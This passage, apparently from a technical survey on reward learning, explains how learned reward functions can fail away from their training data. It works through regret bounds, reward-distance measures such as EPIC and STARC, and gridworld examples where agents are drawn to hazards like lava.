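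Dandapanthula and colleagues prove a bound for any finite set of outputs under this kind of training. Let $J_\beta$ be the average true reward minus the penalty for departing from the starting policy, and let $\pi_r$ and $\pi_{\hat r}$ be the policies that result from training on the true and the learned reward. Then

$$J_\beta(\pi_r) - J_\beta(\pi_{\hat r}) \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{2}\; C\; \mathrm{Var}_{\mathcal D}(r - \hat r)$$

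The left side is the regret. The variance on the right measures the error of the learned reward on data from a distribution $\mathcal D$, and is unaffected by any constant difference between the two rewards. C is a coverage factor. Each blend of the two rewards, in any proportion, would produce a policy, and C is the largest ratio, across all these policies and all outputs, of an output's probability under the policy to its probability under $\mathcal D$. If training can make an output common that never appears in the data, C is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

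In the example, with $\mathcal D$ equal to the starting policy, the error is 0.004 and C is about 957. The bound on regret is then about 19, and the actual regret is 1.6. The bound is loose, but it shows that a small average error guarantees little when coverage is poor. The theorem applies to a deterministic gridworld if each complete run from a fixed start counts as one output.

Other recent results also tie regret to coverage. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) finds that an agent that simply maximises its learned reward needs data covering every policy it might choose, while a suitably cautious algorithm needs coverage only of the best one. A language model can move off the training data because users send different prompts or because training changes its answers to the same prompts, and *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) separates these two causes.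 A gridworld agent can likewise meet unfamiliar states because its episodes begin somewhere new or because its policy has changed.

Accuracy does partly predict how well a reward model will perform. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models for a language model, each on data with a different share of labels flipped at random. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and measured how well the other nine did in its place. The correlation between accuracy and the resulting performance was 0.75 when the optimiser only picked the best of several sampled answers, and 0.64 with reinforcement learning, which changes the language model's behaviour more. Reward models with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different performance. Under reinforcement learning, the most informative test pairs paired a high-ranking answer with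 a middling one, which fits the idea that accuracy matters most in the region where the optimiser ends up. Random label flips are also a fairly mild fault. Accuracy might predict performance less well when a spurious feature causes the errors, because those errors all point in the same direction.

A reward model can rank every possible output correctly and still provide a poor training signal. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that, in a simple setting, for any starting policy there is a perfectly accurate reward model such that training with it improves the true reward arbitrarily more slowly than training with a much less accurate one. Accuracy measures only whether the better output gets the higher reward, not by how much. If the gaps between rewards are tiny, the agent gets almost no signal about how to change.

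### Inspecting the reward directly

If test scores can't settle whether a reward is right, researchers can instead examine what it responds to. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) does this for an 11 × 11 gridworld where an agent must reach a goal block. In each episode, the block appears at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The agent earns 1 for covering the block and 0 otherwise. The reward network takes two greyscale images, one from before a move and one from after. Michaud and colleagues trained it directly on the true reward for an expert's moves, which should be easier to learn from than human comparisons.

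Michaud and colleagues first computed saliency maps, which use the size of the gradient to show how much the reward would change after a tiny change in each input. The correct rule needs both images, because the first shows where the goal is and the second shows whether the agent now covers it. But the gradients were large for the second image and very small for the first. The researchers therefore suspected that the network had learned a different rule, which gives 0 if a goal block is visible after the move and 1 if none is. The two rules always agree in the training data, because there is exactly one block and the agent hides it by standing on it.

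To test the idea, they built transitions by hand that could not occur in the original environment. Such cases are called counterfactual inputs.

| Hand-made transition | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal block anywhere | 0 | close to 1 |
| Two goal blocks, agent reaches one | 1 | close to 0 |
| Many goal blocks, agent reaches one | 1 | negative |

All three results fit the suspected rule better than the true one, although the negative value suggests that the network roughly subtracts some amount for each visible block. The gradients alone would not have shown this, because they describe only small changes around one input. They are more useful for choosing which inputs to try.

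Tien and colleagues applied the same kind of map to the feeding reward. The gradient for the signed difference should change sign once the spoon passes the mouth, but it stayed positive and nearly constant. For Reacher, they also had to check how much each input varied during a run, because the gradient for joint speed was small.

Michaud and colleagues blurred parts of the screen in Atari games and recorded how the predicted reward changed. The reward model for *Seaquest* responded most to the score display, which updates as soon as the player earns a point. In *Breakout*, where the score updates one step late, the model responded mostly to the ball.

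### When a wrong reward does no harm

Michaud and colleagues then placed the gridworld agent in a map with goal blocks in both corners. The learned reward was about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative otherwise, whereas the true values are 1 and 0. Yet agents trained in this map on the learned reward earned almost the same true return as agents trained on the true reward. Covering a block still removed it from view, so reaching a goal earned the highest learned reward.

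The *Seaquest* result was similar. With the score on screen, an agent trained on the learned reward earned 712 points, against 1,746 for one trained on the true reward. Without the score, the figures were 540 and 934. The learned reward became much noisier without the score, its most important input, but the agent trained on it did no worse relative to the one trained on the true reward.

Some differences between rewards never matter. Multiplying a reward by a positive number changes no decision. Neither does potential shaping, which assigns each state a potential Φ and adds

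$$\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from s to s′. With γ = 1, an agent that moves from a potential of 2 to a potential of 5 gains 3, and it loses 3 if it goes back. Circling therefore earns nothing, unlike in the earlier cases where a learned reward treated progress as an end in itself. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, cite a proof that two rewards rank all policies identically in a given environment exactly when they differ only by positive scaling, by potential shaping, or by moving reward among the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average.

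A wrong reward is harmless if the policy that the agent learns from it is good under the true reward. Whether this holds depends on the environment. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with three states in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, and nobody notices the mistake. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least.

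Michaud and colleagues imagine a similar change to their gridworld, adding an object that removes every goal block when the agent touches it. The learned reward would then lead the agent to the object, and the agent's true return would be zero. Saliency maps can show that the reward depends on visible goal blocks, but an engineer cannot learn from them whether the agent will ever encounter a situation where this matters. They also treat all changes in the output alike, even though doubling every reward has no effect on behaviour, while a tiny change that swaps the ranking of the two best states may send the agent somewhere else.

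### Measuring the distance between two rewards

The raw numerical difference between two rewards has the same weakness. As Skalse and colleagues point out, a reward with very small values is numerically close to its own negative, although the two rank all policies in opposite orders. Gleave and colleagues designed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores scaling and potential shaping. It first converts each reward function to a standard form:

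$$R_{\text{std}}(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - m(s) + \gamma\, m(s') - \gamma\, \bar m$$

Here m(x) is the average reward for leaving state x when the action and the next state are both random, and m̄ is the average of m over random states. If shaping raises the potential of s, then R(s, a, s′) falls, but so does the average reward for leaving s, and subtracting this average cancels the change. The other two terms cancel the potential of s′ and any constant. EPIC then takes a sample of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards. The distance is

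$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

which is 0 for a perfect correlation and 1 for a perfectly negative one.

EPIC can reveal differences between rewards that a trained agent's behaviour may not show. Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards in a 3 × 3 gridworld, one of which included a cliff worth −4. If every move works as intended, both rewards have the same optimal policy. If the agent may slip, the best policy under the cliff reward accepts a penalty of 1 to walk further from the edge. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, so EPIC detects the difference without testing an agent in a gridworld where it can slip.

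Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret from optimising the wrong reward is at most

$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

where ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the true reward. K is a coverage factor like C in the earlier bound. It must be large enough that K times the coverage distribution is at least the probability of every transition, at every time step, under the optimal policies for both rewards. If the coverage distribution omits a transition that one of these policies makes, no finite K exists and the theorem does not apply. Uniform coverage avoids this in a finite environment, but the guarantee is then weak. For a grid with eleven cells and four moves, K can be as large as 484. With γ = 0.99, the number multiplying the distance can reach about 770,000, even before it includes the size of the reward.

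To show the danger of narrow coverage, Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage for a maze. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. They measured its distance from the true reward with transitions from three sources:

| Coverage | Distance of Mirage | Distance of a reward learned from comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Random exploration | 0.017 | 0.069 |
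| Expert behaviour | 0.00005 | 0.100 |
| Mixture of both | 0.397 | 0.057 |

On random or expert data, Mirage looks better than the reward learned from comparisons. But agents trained on Mirage had an average return of −30.4, compared with −5.6 for the other reward and −5.2 for the true one. Mirage's fault showed up only on data that mixed expert and random behaviour, because the expert behaviour took the agent round the wall and the random moves then took it off the direct path to the goal.

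Tien and colleagues found the same dependence in feeding rewards learned from comparisons. On the training data, a reward learned from probabilistic raters had a smaller EPIC distance from the true reward than one learned from error-free labels (0.136 against 0.165), but on the states that agents visited during reinforcement learning, its distance was larger (0.164 against 0.130). When they hid the food from the reward network, however, the distance was large even on the training data, at 0.684 against 0.165 with full information. EPIC can therefore catch some faults on the training data, but the more deceptive ones show up only on other data.

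STARC, a family of distances proposed by Skalse and colleagues, also accounts for how the environment responds to actions. It bounds worst-case regret from both sides, so a large distance implies that some policy change can look good under one reward and do substantial harm under the other. EPIC has no such lower bound. In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, and EPIC had 0.778. Estimates are less reliable in large environments. In a simulated robot arm, sampling gave a STARC distance of about 0.9 between two equivalent rewards whose true distance is 0, although the estimates for all non-equivalent pairs were higher. Computing EPIC distances exactly requires every transition, which *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes is feasible only in small environments.

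All of these comparisons need a true reward, which is easy to supply in a gridworld but usually unavailable in practice. Gleave and colleagues suggest building one good substitute from a large set of human data and measuring other rewards against it. Where no substitute exists, they propose comparing rewards learned by different methods or from different data and placing more trust in those that agree. This would help with errors specific to one method or dataset, but if every dataset contains the same spurious correlation, the rewards may agree because they share the same mistake.

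## Why the error does most harm near hazards

People who teach a robot a task try not to crash it, so their demonstrations avoid dangerous places, as do most of the clips and states they later compare or label. The learned reward still assigns a value to every dangerous place, based on the features it shares with familiar ones. The agent then searches everything it could do for the highest total reward. If the learned reward overvalues a hazard, the agent may go straight to it.

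### Careful data leave the hazard unlabelled

Zhou and Li (2017), in *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning*, measured how large this effect can be. Their agent crosses an 8 × 8 grid containing some unsafe cells, from the upper left corner to the lower right, and each move has a 20% chance of being random. Even an expert policy, optimal under the true reward, has a 24.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps. Zhou and Li gave an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm 10,000 demonstrations by this expert, none of which entered an unsafe cell. The learned reward was high around the goal and about the same in the unsafe cells as in their neighbours. The agent that optimised it had an 82.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell.

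The expert fails about one time in four, so the 10,000 clean runs used as demonstrations were presumably selected from its successes. Such selection is realistic. Zhou and Li point out that people tend to demonstrate only successes, because demonstrating a failure might mean wrecking a vehicle.

Two of the algorithm's four inputs measured how close the agent was to the cells with the lowest true reward, so it had the right features. When Zhou and Li also supplied examples of runs that end in unsafe cells, the algorithm learned low rewards for those cells and the agent's risk fell to 19.0%.

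If a demonstrator walks round a patch of ground when a straight line would be shorter, an algorithm can infer that the patch is worth avoiding. But this only works when the hazard is in the way. In the corridor with a goal at cell 0 and lava at cell 10, a demonstrator who starts in cell 3 walks to cell 0, and would do the same if cell 10 held a second goal.

Asking people questions during training doesn't necessarily supply the missing information about hazards. In a navigation task with a trap, *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) found that agents trained with methods that could ask only about visited states tended to stay out of the trap during training, learned nothing about it, and often fell in afterwards.

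### The choice in the corridor

The glowing corridor shows where such an error takes effect. The reward function learned without lava labels correctly assigned +10 to the goal, but assigned +5 to the lava instead of −10. Each move subtracts 1 from the total reward.

Let x be the agent's cell number, which is also its distance from the goal. The lava is 10 − x steps away. The agent therefore chooses the lava when

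$$5 - (10 - x) > 10 - x$$

which means when x is greater than 7.5.

| Start | Learned return at goal | Learned return at lava | Choice | True return | Best true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 7 | 3 | 2 | Goal | 3 | 3 |
| Cell 8 | 2 | 3 | Lava | −12 | 2 |
| Cell 9 | 1 | 4 | Lava | −11 | 1 |

The agent behaves perfectly from cells 1 to 7, although the learned reward for lava is wrong by 15 points throughout. The error changes the agent's behaviour only once the agent is close enough to choose the lava over its other options.

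If the learned reward for lava is v instead of 5, and the goal stays at +10, the agent chooses the lava when x is greater than 10 − v/2. In the earlier examples, a brighter glow reading, or nine sensors that all record the glow, raised v to +9. At +9, the agent enters the lava from cells 6, 7, 8 and 9, but it never enters the lava if v is 0.

The learned reward for lava can also have the wrong sign without causing harm in this corridor. In the earlier calculation with 100 goal labels and a fairly strong penalty on large weights, a single lava label gives lava a learned reward of +2.8, and the agent enters it only from cell 9. With two lava labels, the reward is still about +1.3, but the goal is now better even from cell 9, by about 0.1. A small change in the corridor could remove that margin.

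Poor coverage would matter less if unfamiliar places were all harmless. Suppose cell 10 held a glowing dead end with a true reward of 0 instead of lava. The learned reward would be the same, and so would the agent's choice from cell 8. The agent's true return would be −2, a loss of 4 compared with walking to the goal. With lava, the loss is 14. Mistakes about hazards therefore do the most harm, and hazards are also what the data cover least.

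### Missing penalties, false attractions and false penalties

A missing penalty means that the learned reward gives a hazard about the same value as ordinary ground. In the corridor this is the case v = 0, and it does no harm because the lava is a dead end with no reward. On an open map, the agent will cross the lava whenever that shortens its route by even one step. The agent also has no reason to keep its distance, which matters if it can slip, as in the cliff example from Gleave and colleagues. In Zhou and Li's grid, a missing penalty did serious harm because the agent's route to the goal ran through the unsafe cells.

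A false attraction makes the hazard appear more rewarding than ordinary ground, so the agent may make a detour to reach it. Two examples are the glowing lava and Michaud and colleagues' hypothetical goal-removing object.

Errors need not be biased upwards for this to happen. Suppose the learned reward for each unfamiliar place is off by a normally distributed random amount, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The largest overestimate among ten such places is 1.5 on average, and among a hundred it is 2.5. The optimiser will tend to find these overestimates if it can reach them, and it avoids the places that it undervalues. A bigger map therefore gives the optimiser more chances to find a large overestimate, even if the average error stays the same.

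*Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (Huang, Wu et al., 2018) tested a random guess of this kind. The expert worked on a 10 × 10 grid with four types of terrain, and the agent then had to cross a 50 × 50 grid with a fifth type. A baseline agent used the correct weights for the first four types and a random weight for the fifth. It crossed the unknown terrain, whereas a cautious agent avoided it completely. However, the comparison counts steps on unfamiliar terrain, which could have been harmless.

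A false penalty is the opposite error, where the learned reward makes a safe place look bad. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a cart balances a pole on a track with an unexplained block on either side of the centre. One expert worked on a track with only the blue block, on the left, and kept to the right. An agent that learned from this expert and assumed the worst about anything unknown stayed in a narrow strip near the centre, avoiding both blocks. A second expert worked on a track with only the yellow block, on the right, and moved past it freely. After learning from both experts, the agent used more of the right-hand side.

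False penalties usually cause a detour or a missed opportunity, and they are hard to notice because an agent that avoids a place has no accident there and collects no evidence that it is safe. But they can also cause accidents. Suppose a corridor without the glow has red lava, which people have correctly labelled as −10. If they have never labelled any red floor, the smallest fit gives −5 to being lava and −5 to being red. Somebody then paints cells 2, 3 and 4 red. An agent in cell 9 now expects a return of 10 − 9 − 15 = −14 from walking to the goal and −10 − 1 = −11 from walking into the lava. It therefore walks into the lava to avoid the harmless paint, even though the lava's learned reward is correct.

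### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, built a gridworld called Lavaland to study rewards that leave out a hazard. A robot has to reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. Its designer has in mind a training map with 70% dirt, 30% grass and no lava, and chooses a reward that works well there. The robot then moves through test maps with 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava.

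The baseline is a literal agent, which plans the best route under the reward it is given. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare it with agents that consider which other rewards the designer might have meant. In the simpler conditions the reward is not fitted to human data, so Lavaland is not strictly a test of learned rewards. But the training map leaves the value of lava undetermined, as the labels in the corridor did.

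In the side-effect condition, the robot has one indicator for each type of terrain, including lava. The lava indicator is always zero on the training map, so any weight on it produces the same behaviour there. In the paper's illustration, the designer's reward has no lava penalty, and the literal agent drives straight through the lava to reach the target. In the experiment, however, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew the rewards at random, so some would penalise lava by chance and others would favour it. The failure rate therefore combines failures from missing penalties with failures from rewards that favour lava, and it doesn't measure how often a human designer would forget the lava.

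The two-sensor condition is closer to the glowing goal. Two sensors each provide three indicators, for grass, dirt and target, and they always agree on the training map. On the test map, lava looks like grass to one sensor and like a target to the other. The effect depends on which sensor the reward relies on. As an illustration, let a target be worth +1, dirt +0.1 and grass −0.2, which are the values that the paper uses in its harder version:

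| Sensor that the reward uses | Reward for a target | Reward for lava |
|---|---|---|
| The one that reports lava as grass | +1 | −0.2 |
| Both equally | +1 | +0.4 |
| The one that reports lava as a target | +1 | +1 |

All three rewards are identical on the training map. A penalty on squared weights would split the weight equally, which would still make lava four times as attractive as dirt. If all the weight is on the mistaken sensor, the literal agent goes to the lava or the real target, whichever is closer.

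The harder version removes the indicators. In each cell, the robot observes 50 numbers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution whose centre and spread depend on the terrain. In one variant, the designer takes 1,000 samples of grass, dirt and target and fits a linear reward to them by regression. The samples contain no lava because the designer has forgotten that it might exist.

Suppose temperature is the only feature, with grass at 10 degrees, dirt at 15 and the target at 30. A straight line with a slope of 0.06 per degree fits their rewards of −0.2, +0.1 and +1 exactly. Lava at 1,000 degrees would then get a reward of about +59. With different temperatures, the line might have sloped the other way and given lava a large penalty. Fifty features make the result harder to predict, but lava's reward still depends on where it happens to lie along the directions that the regression uses to separate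 grass, dirt and the target.

In the other variant, the designer trains a classifier to label each cell as grass, dirt or target, and the robot gets the reward for that label. This limits how far the reward can overvalue lava, since no cell can be worth more than a target. The literal agent still did worse than with the regression. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that the classifier has a relatively good chance of mistaking at least one lava cell for a target. For example, if each map had 100 cells, five of them lava, and each lava cell had an independent one-in-three chance of being mistaken for a target, the classifier would make at least one such mistake on 87% of maps.

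The paper measures unsafe behaviour directly, as the share of runs in which the robot enters at least one lava cell. The results are in a bar chart without printed values. Its scale ends at 40% for the two conditions with indicators and at 80% for the harder version, which gives only a rough ceiling on the literal agent's failure rates. The agents that allowed for other possible rewards entered lava less often.

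Even a high rate would not show that the literal agent was seeking out lava. If lava cells were scattered independently over 5% of the map, a ten-cell route chosen without regard to them would cross lava 40% of the time. Lavaland's maps tend to cluster cells of the same terrain, which should lower the figure. Still, a missing penalty for lava could account for many of the failures, so an agent completely indifferent to lava would be a useful further baseline.

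### Confusing Minigrid

Confusing Minigrid, a benchmark by Chen and colleagues, tests rewards learned from comparisons. In three of its six tasks (Empty, Dynamic Obstacles and Lava), the spurious feature is a glass of water that settles when the agent stops. The training and test environments are the same in these three tasks, so any failure comes from a change in the agent's behaviour.

In the Lava task, the agent can reach the goal through a gap in a row of lava cells. In Dynamic Obstacles, objects appear at random and sometimes block the agent's path. Chen and colleagues included Dynamic Obstacles because the water may be still when the agent is blocked away from the goal, which could help the learner discover that still water is not the objective.

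The other three tasks change between training and testing. Lava-Position has the same lava, but the goal is usually in one place during training and can appear elsewhere in the test. In Go to Door, the correct door is usually in the upper wall during training. In Fetch, the agent has to pick up a key, and most keys are yellow during training. The spurious arrangement appears with 90% probability in all three training versions, so the learner could discover from roughly one layout in ten that position or colour is not what matters.

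For each task, Chen and colleagues recorded runs by a nearly random policy, an expert policy and one in between. They limited runs with a return of 5 or less to 10% of the data, to imitate settings where serious failures are too damaging to record often. They then used the standard method to fit a reward to 300 comparisons (600 for Lava-Position and Go to Door) and trained a new agent on that reward. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the true return over five repeat runs with different random seeds.

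| Task | Spurious feature | True return, standard method |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Still water | 12.90 ± 8.20 |
| Dynamic Obstacles | Still water | 7.17 ± 6.56 |
| Lava | Still water | 8.70 ± 12.83 |
| Lava-Position | Position of the goal | 3.51 ± 1.26 |
| Fetch | Colour of the key | 10.60 ± 2.85 |
| Go to Door | Position of the door | 1.58 ± 0.31 |

The standard deviation on Lava is larger than the mean, which suggests that some runs succeed and others fail completely, rather than every agent learning a slightly worse version of the right behaviour. Chen and colleagues also explain the results this way, attributing the difference between methods to how often the learned reward ends up favouring the spurious goal.

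To estimate how many of the five standard runs failed, we assume that a successful run earns about 18, because the paper's own method, IMPEC, which chooses its comparisons more carefully, had a return of 17.65 ± 1.97 on Lava. If two of the five runs failed with a return of about −5 each, the mean would be 8.8 and the standard deviation about 12.6, very close to the published figures. One failure or three would fit much less well. In a separate experiment with 25 seeds, six runs of the standard method (24%) had a final return of 10 or less. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 12% to 43%, so a true failure rate of two in five would be consistent with this result. The learned reward seems to rely on the wrong feature in a substantial minority of runs, and chance determines which ones.

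On Lava-Position, by contrast, the standard method had a low mean and a small standard deviation, so it did poorly every time instead of failing now and then. The task may also be harder in other ways, since IMPEC reached only 7.21.

An agent can earn a low return without entering the lava. If it stops on ordinary floor to keep its water still, it earns nothing under the true reward but is safe. Chen and colleagues designed the Lava task partly to find out whether an agent that pursues the wrong feature will at least avoid the lava, but they report only returns, not how often agents stood on it.

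At least one of the five runs on Lava probably had a negative return. If all five returns were zero or more, a mean of 8.70 and a standard deviation of 12.83 would require at least one run to earn about 24, well above what IMPEC's successful agents typically earned. Lava is the only source of negative reward that the paper describes for this task.

Still water alone would not draw an agent to the lava, but it would give the agent no reason to stop on the floor instead. Only a learned penalty for lava could provide that reason, and at most a tenth of the data came from runs that ended badly. On this reading, the failed agents were wrongly attracted to standing still and had not learned a penalty for standing on lava. Counting the steps on lava for each seed would show whether this is right.

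## Testing a learned reward from different start states

In the glowing corridor, with the goal at cell 0 and the lava at cell 10, the learned reward for lava is +5 instead of −10. An agent that optimises this reward still behaves as its designer wants from seven of the nine possible starting cells, so a test of its behaviour reveals the fault only if the agent starts in one of the other two.

Changing the agent's start state is an easy way to look for faults in a learned reward, since it needs no new map or data. The results are harder to interpret, because an agent can fail from a new start state for reasons unrelated to the reward.

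### How a narrow set of starts hides a fault

The value of a policy is an average over start states. One policy can be optimal from every state at once, so regret is an average over start states too:

$$\text{regret}(\pi) = \sum_{s} p_0(s)\,\bigl[V^{*}(s) - V^{\pi}(s)\bigr]$$

Here $p_0(s)$ is the probability that an episode begins in state s, and $V^{*}(s)$ and $V^{\pi}(s)$ are the true returns from s under the best policy and the tested policy. A start state with probability zero adds nothing to the sum, however badly the agent behaves there.

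In the corridor, the regret is 0 from cells 1 to 7, 14 from cell 8 and 12 from cell 9. Depending on the starts, the same agent can look perfect or hopeless:

| Starts, all equally likely | Share of runs that end in lava | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Cells 1 to 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Cells 1 to 9 | 2/9 (22%) | 26/9 (2.9) |
| Cells 7 to 9 | 2/3 (67%) | 26/3 (8.7) |
| Cell 8 only | 1 (100%) | 14 |

If one episode in a thousand began in cell 8 and the rest in cells 1 to 7, the mean regret would be 0.014, which is too small to notice beside an average return of about 6.

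A few random starts do not reliably reveal the fault. Three independent draws from the nine cells all land in cells 1 to 7 with probability (7/9)³, or about 0.47, so they miss the fault almost half the time. A 95% chance of finding it takes twelve random draws, more than the nine tests needed to try every cell once.

Adding random moves doesn't replace testing from new start states either. Suppose each move goes the wrong way 10% of the time and the policy doesn't change. An agent that starts in cell 7 ends up in the lava in about 10% of runs, because one slip takes it to cell 8, where it turns towards the lava. An agent that starts in cell 3 ends up in the lava in only about one run in 66,000.

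A learned reward that gives good results from one start state can give arbitrarily bad results from another. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) prove this in *Do we use the Right Measure?* for robot planning problems, each with its own initial state, goals and constraints. Even if the learned weights are close to optimal on a training problem, the resulting plan on a test problem can earn an arbitrarily small share of the best possible reward.

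In one example, a car that cannot turn sharply has to trade off path length against jerky steering. The user weights the two equally, and two estimates of that weighting err by the same amount in opposite directions. On one route, the first estimate has a regret of 0.08 and the second has a regret of 0.52. With a different destination, the regrets are 0.17 and 0, so the second estimate is better there.

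Across randomly generated problems, the correlation between training and test scores averaged 0.44 for the car, 0.48 for a driving simulation and 0.80 for a robot that serves drinks. Individual correlations ranged from −0.57 to 1.00. Wilde and Alonso-Mora drew the weights at random instead of learning them, so the correlations reflect the planning problems, not any particular learning method.

### A trap near the new start

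In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues tested learned rewards from a new start beside a hazard. Their agent moves freely in a unit square, with a goal region in the lower left and a trap region in the upper right. During training, it starts at (0, 0), near the goal. In the test it starts in the opposite corner, (1, 1), and has to go round the trap. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps of at most 0.01 each, which is enough to cross the square several times.

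A simulated user labels each move as good if it ends in the goal, unsafe if it ends in the trap and neutral otherwise. Four neural networks learn to predict the labels. The learned reward is their average prediction, with a good move worth +1, an unsafe one −10 and a neutral one 0. The initial data are a few imperfect demonstrations from the training start state.

Reddy and colleagues compared two baselines for collecting more labels, both using real runs from the training start state. One follows the best policy under the current learned reward, as Christiano and colleagues did, and the other moves at random.

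Neither baseline ever reached the goal from the new corner. The agents fell into the trap in 75% of test runs, and the reward models failed to recognise a single unsafe state. From the training corner, the same baselines did as well as the paper's own method or better, so an ordinary test would have given no warning. (The paper's method, which can ask the user about places the agent has never visited, produced an agent that stayed out of the trap.)

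One of the two errors in the learned rewards was a missing penalty for unsafe moves. A random walk of 1,000 steps of this size typically ends within about 0.3 of its starting point, far from the upper right corner, and a policy that optimises the learned reward stops at the goal. The data therefore contained few or no unsafe moves. If there were none, the networks could fit every label by giving "unsafe" a probability near zero everywhere, and the −10 penalty would have no effect.

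The other error was a false attraction to areas past the goal. The demonstrations pass through neutral positions in the lower left and end in good positions a little further up and to the right, so being further up and to the right predicts the label about as well as being inside the goal. The baselines' reward models extrapolated this pattern and predicted high reward past the goal in that direction. This does little harm when the agent starts at (0, 0), because the real goal is the nearest place with a high predicted reward. But an agent that starts at (1, 1) is already as far up and to the right as it can go.

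Reddy and colleagues attribute the crashes to the missing penalty, because the agent heads for the goal without knowing about the trap on the way. The false attraction doesn't explain them, since on its own it would keep the agent in its corner. The remaining 25% of runs neither crashed nor succeeded. Some of those agents may have stayed near the corner, but the paper does not break the failures down.

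The experiment separates the reward from the policy well. The agent plans afresh during the test, using the learned reward and a hand-written model of movement, so it is not repeating behaviour learned from the old start state. To set an upper limit for the comparison, the researchers also measured the planner's performance with a reward model fitted to 100 expert and 100 random runs, with equal numbers of good, unsafe and neutral moves.

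The 75% figure is weak evidence of how often such failures happen elsewhere. It comes from three random seeds, with a program in place of a human user. Reddy and colleagues also chose the two corners as a "sanity check", so that methods limited to the training environment should fail.

### When the expert starts somewhere else

A simpler example makes it possible to trace the error to a single feature. Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *DERAIL*, built a set of small diagnostic tasks for algorithms that learn from people. In one of them, InitShift, the agent makes its way down a tree:

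```
                0
           /         \
         1             2
       /   \         /   \
      3     4       5     6
     +1    −1      −1    +2
```

Action 0 takes the left branch and action 1 takes the right. The expert starts at the top and always takes action 1 twice, for a reward of +2. The learner starts at node 1, where action 0 earns +1 and action 1 earns −1. The expert never visits that side of the tree, so the demonstrations don't show which action is better there.

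Choosing at random would earn 0 on average. The algorithms that learn a reward for each combination of state and action did worse. Every step of every demonstration uses action 1, so their learned rewards tended to give it a positive weight, but from node 1 it leads to the penalty. Algorithms whose learned reward depends only on the state scored closer to random. Freire and colleagues ran each algorithm with 15 seeds and calculated the expected return exactly, so the evaluation added no random error.

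Leaving actions out of the reward helps in this tree because the spurious feature is an action, but it would not help in the corridor, where glow is a property of the state.

The method of Christiano and colleagues was the only one tested that solved InitShift, but a version of it failed completely in the trap experiment. In InitShift, the method compared runs that began at the learner's own start, with error-free answers about which run was better. In the trap experiment, its runs began at the old start. The starting point of the labelled runs explains both results better than the use of comparisons instead of demonstrations does.

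### Moving the old policy or training a new one

The quickest start-state test runs the finished policy from a new cell, which tests the reward and the policy together. Suppose an agent in the corridor trained only from cells 1 to 4 and never entered cells 5 to 9. Its actions in those cells are still the defaults set when the programmer initialised the policy. If the default is to move left, the agent walks safely from cell 8 to the goal, and the tester misses the bad reward. If the default is to move right, the agent walks into the lava even if the learned reward is perfect.

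The retraining test avoids this. The tester freezes the learned reward, then trains or plans a new policy on it under the test conditions. From cell 8, the new agent enters the lava because doing so earns more under the learned reward (3 against 2).

An agent that fails from a new start state may lack practice rather than have the wrong goal. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) used expert landings in a lunar lander simulation that began near the top centre of the screen, then started its agent near the top left corner. The agent typically flew off the screen when it could learn only from recordings, but when it could also practise in the simulator, ten recordings were enough for it to learn to move to the centre and land like the expert. The method learns reward and policy together, so the experiment did not test a frozen reward.

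*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) similarly contrasts copying an expert's policy with planning from a reward consistent with the expert's demonstrations. The copied policy has no expert actions to follow in states the expert never visited, so the paper has it act at random there. In a new environment, it may behave meaninglessly even if the start state is unchanged. Planning in the new environment gives the agent a goal in every state, but a reward that fits the demonstrations may still favour lava.

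Retraining can expose a bad reward even when the start states stay the same. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues (2023) compared two kinds of agent for each learned reward. The "sampler" trains alongside the reward and produces the clips for comparison. The "relearner" trains from scratch once the reward is frozen. In the running task HalfCheetah, they varied the sampler's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps but kept the number of comparisons fixed. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each.

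More training produced better samplers but worse relearners, so ranking the rewards by their samplers' performance would have put them in the wrong order. A well-trained sampler produces mostly clips of good running, and McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward model therefore learns too little about how to get from bad running to good. A new agent begins with bad running, so in effect it starts in a part of the task that the data barely cover.

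The cause is easier to see in their gridworld, which has two rooms joined by a narrow doorway and a true reward for staying in the inner room. Samplers learn to stay there, so the data contain little about the outer room, and the network may assign some outer cells a higher reward than any inner cell. With a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the reward was the average of five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The experiment covered 20 seeds. The researchers computed each new policy directly, so failed training could not explain the difference.

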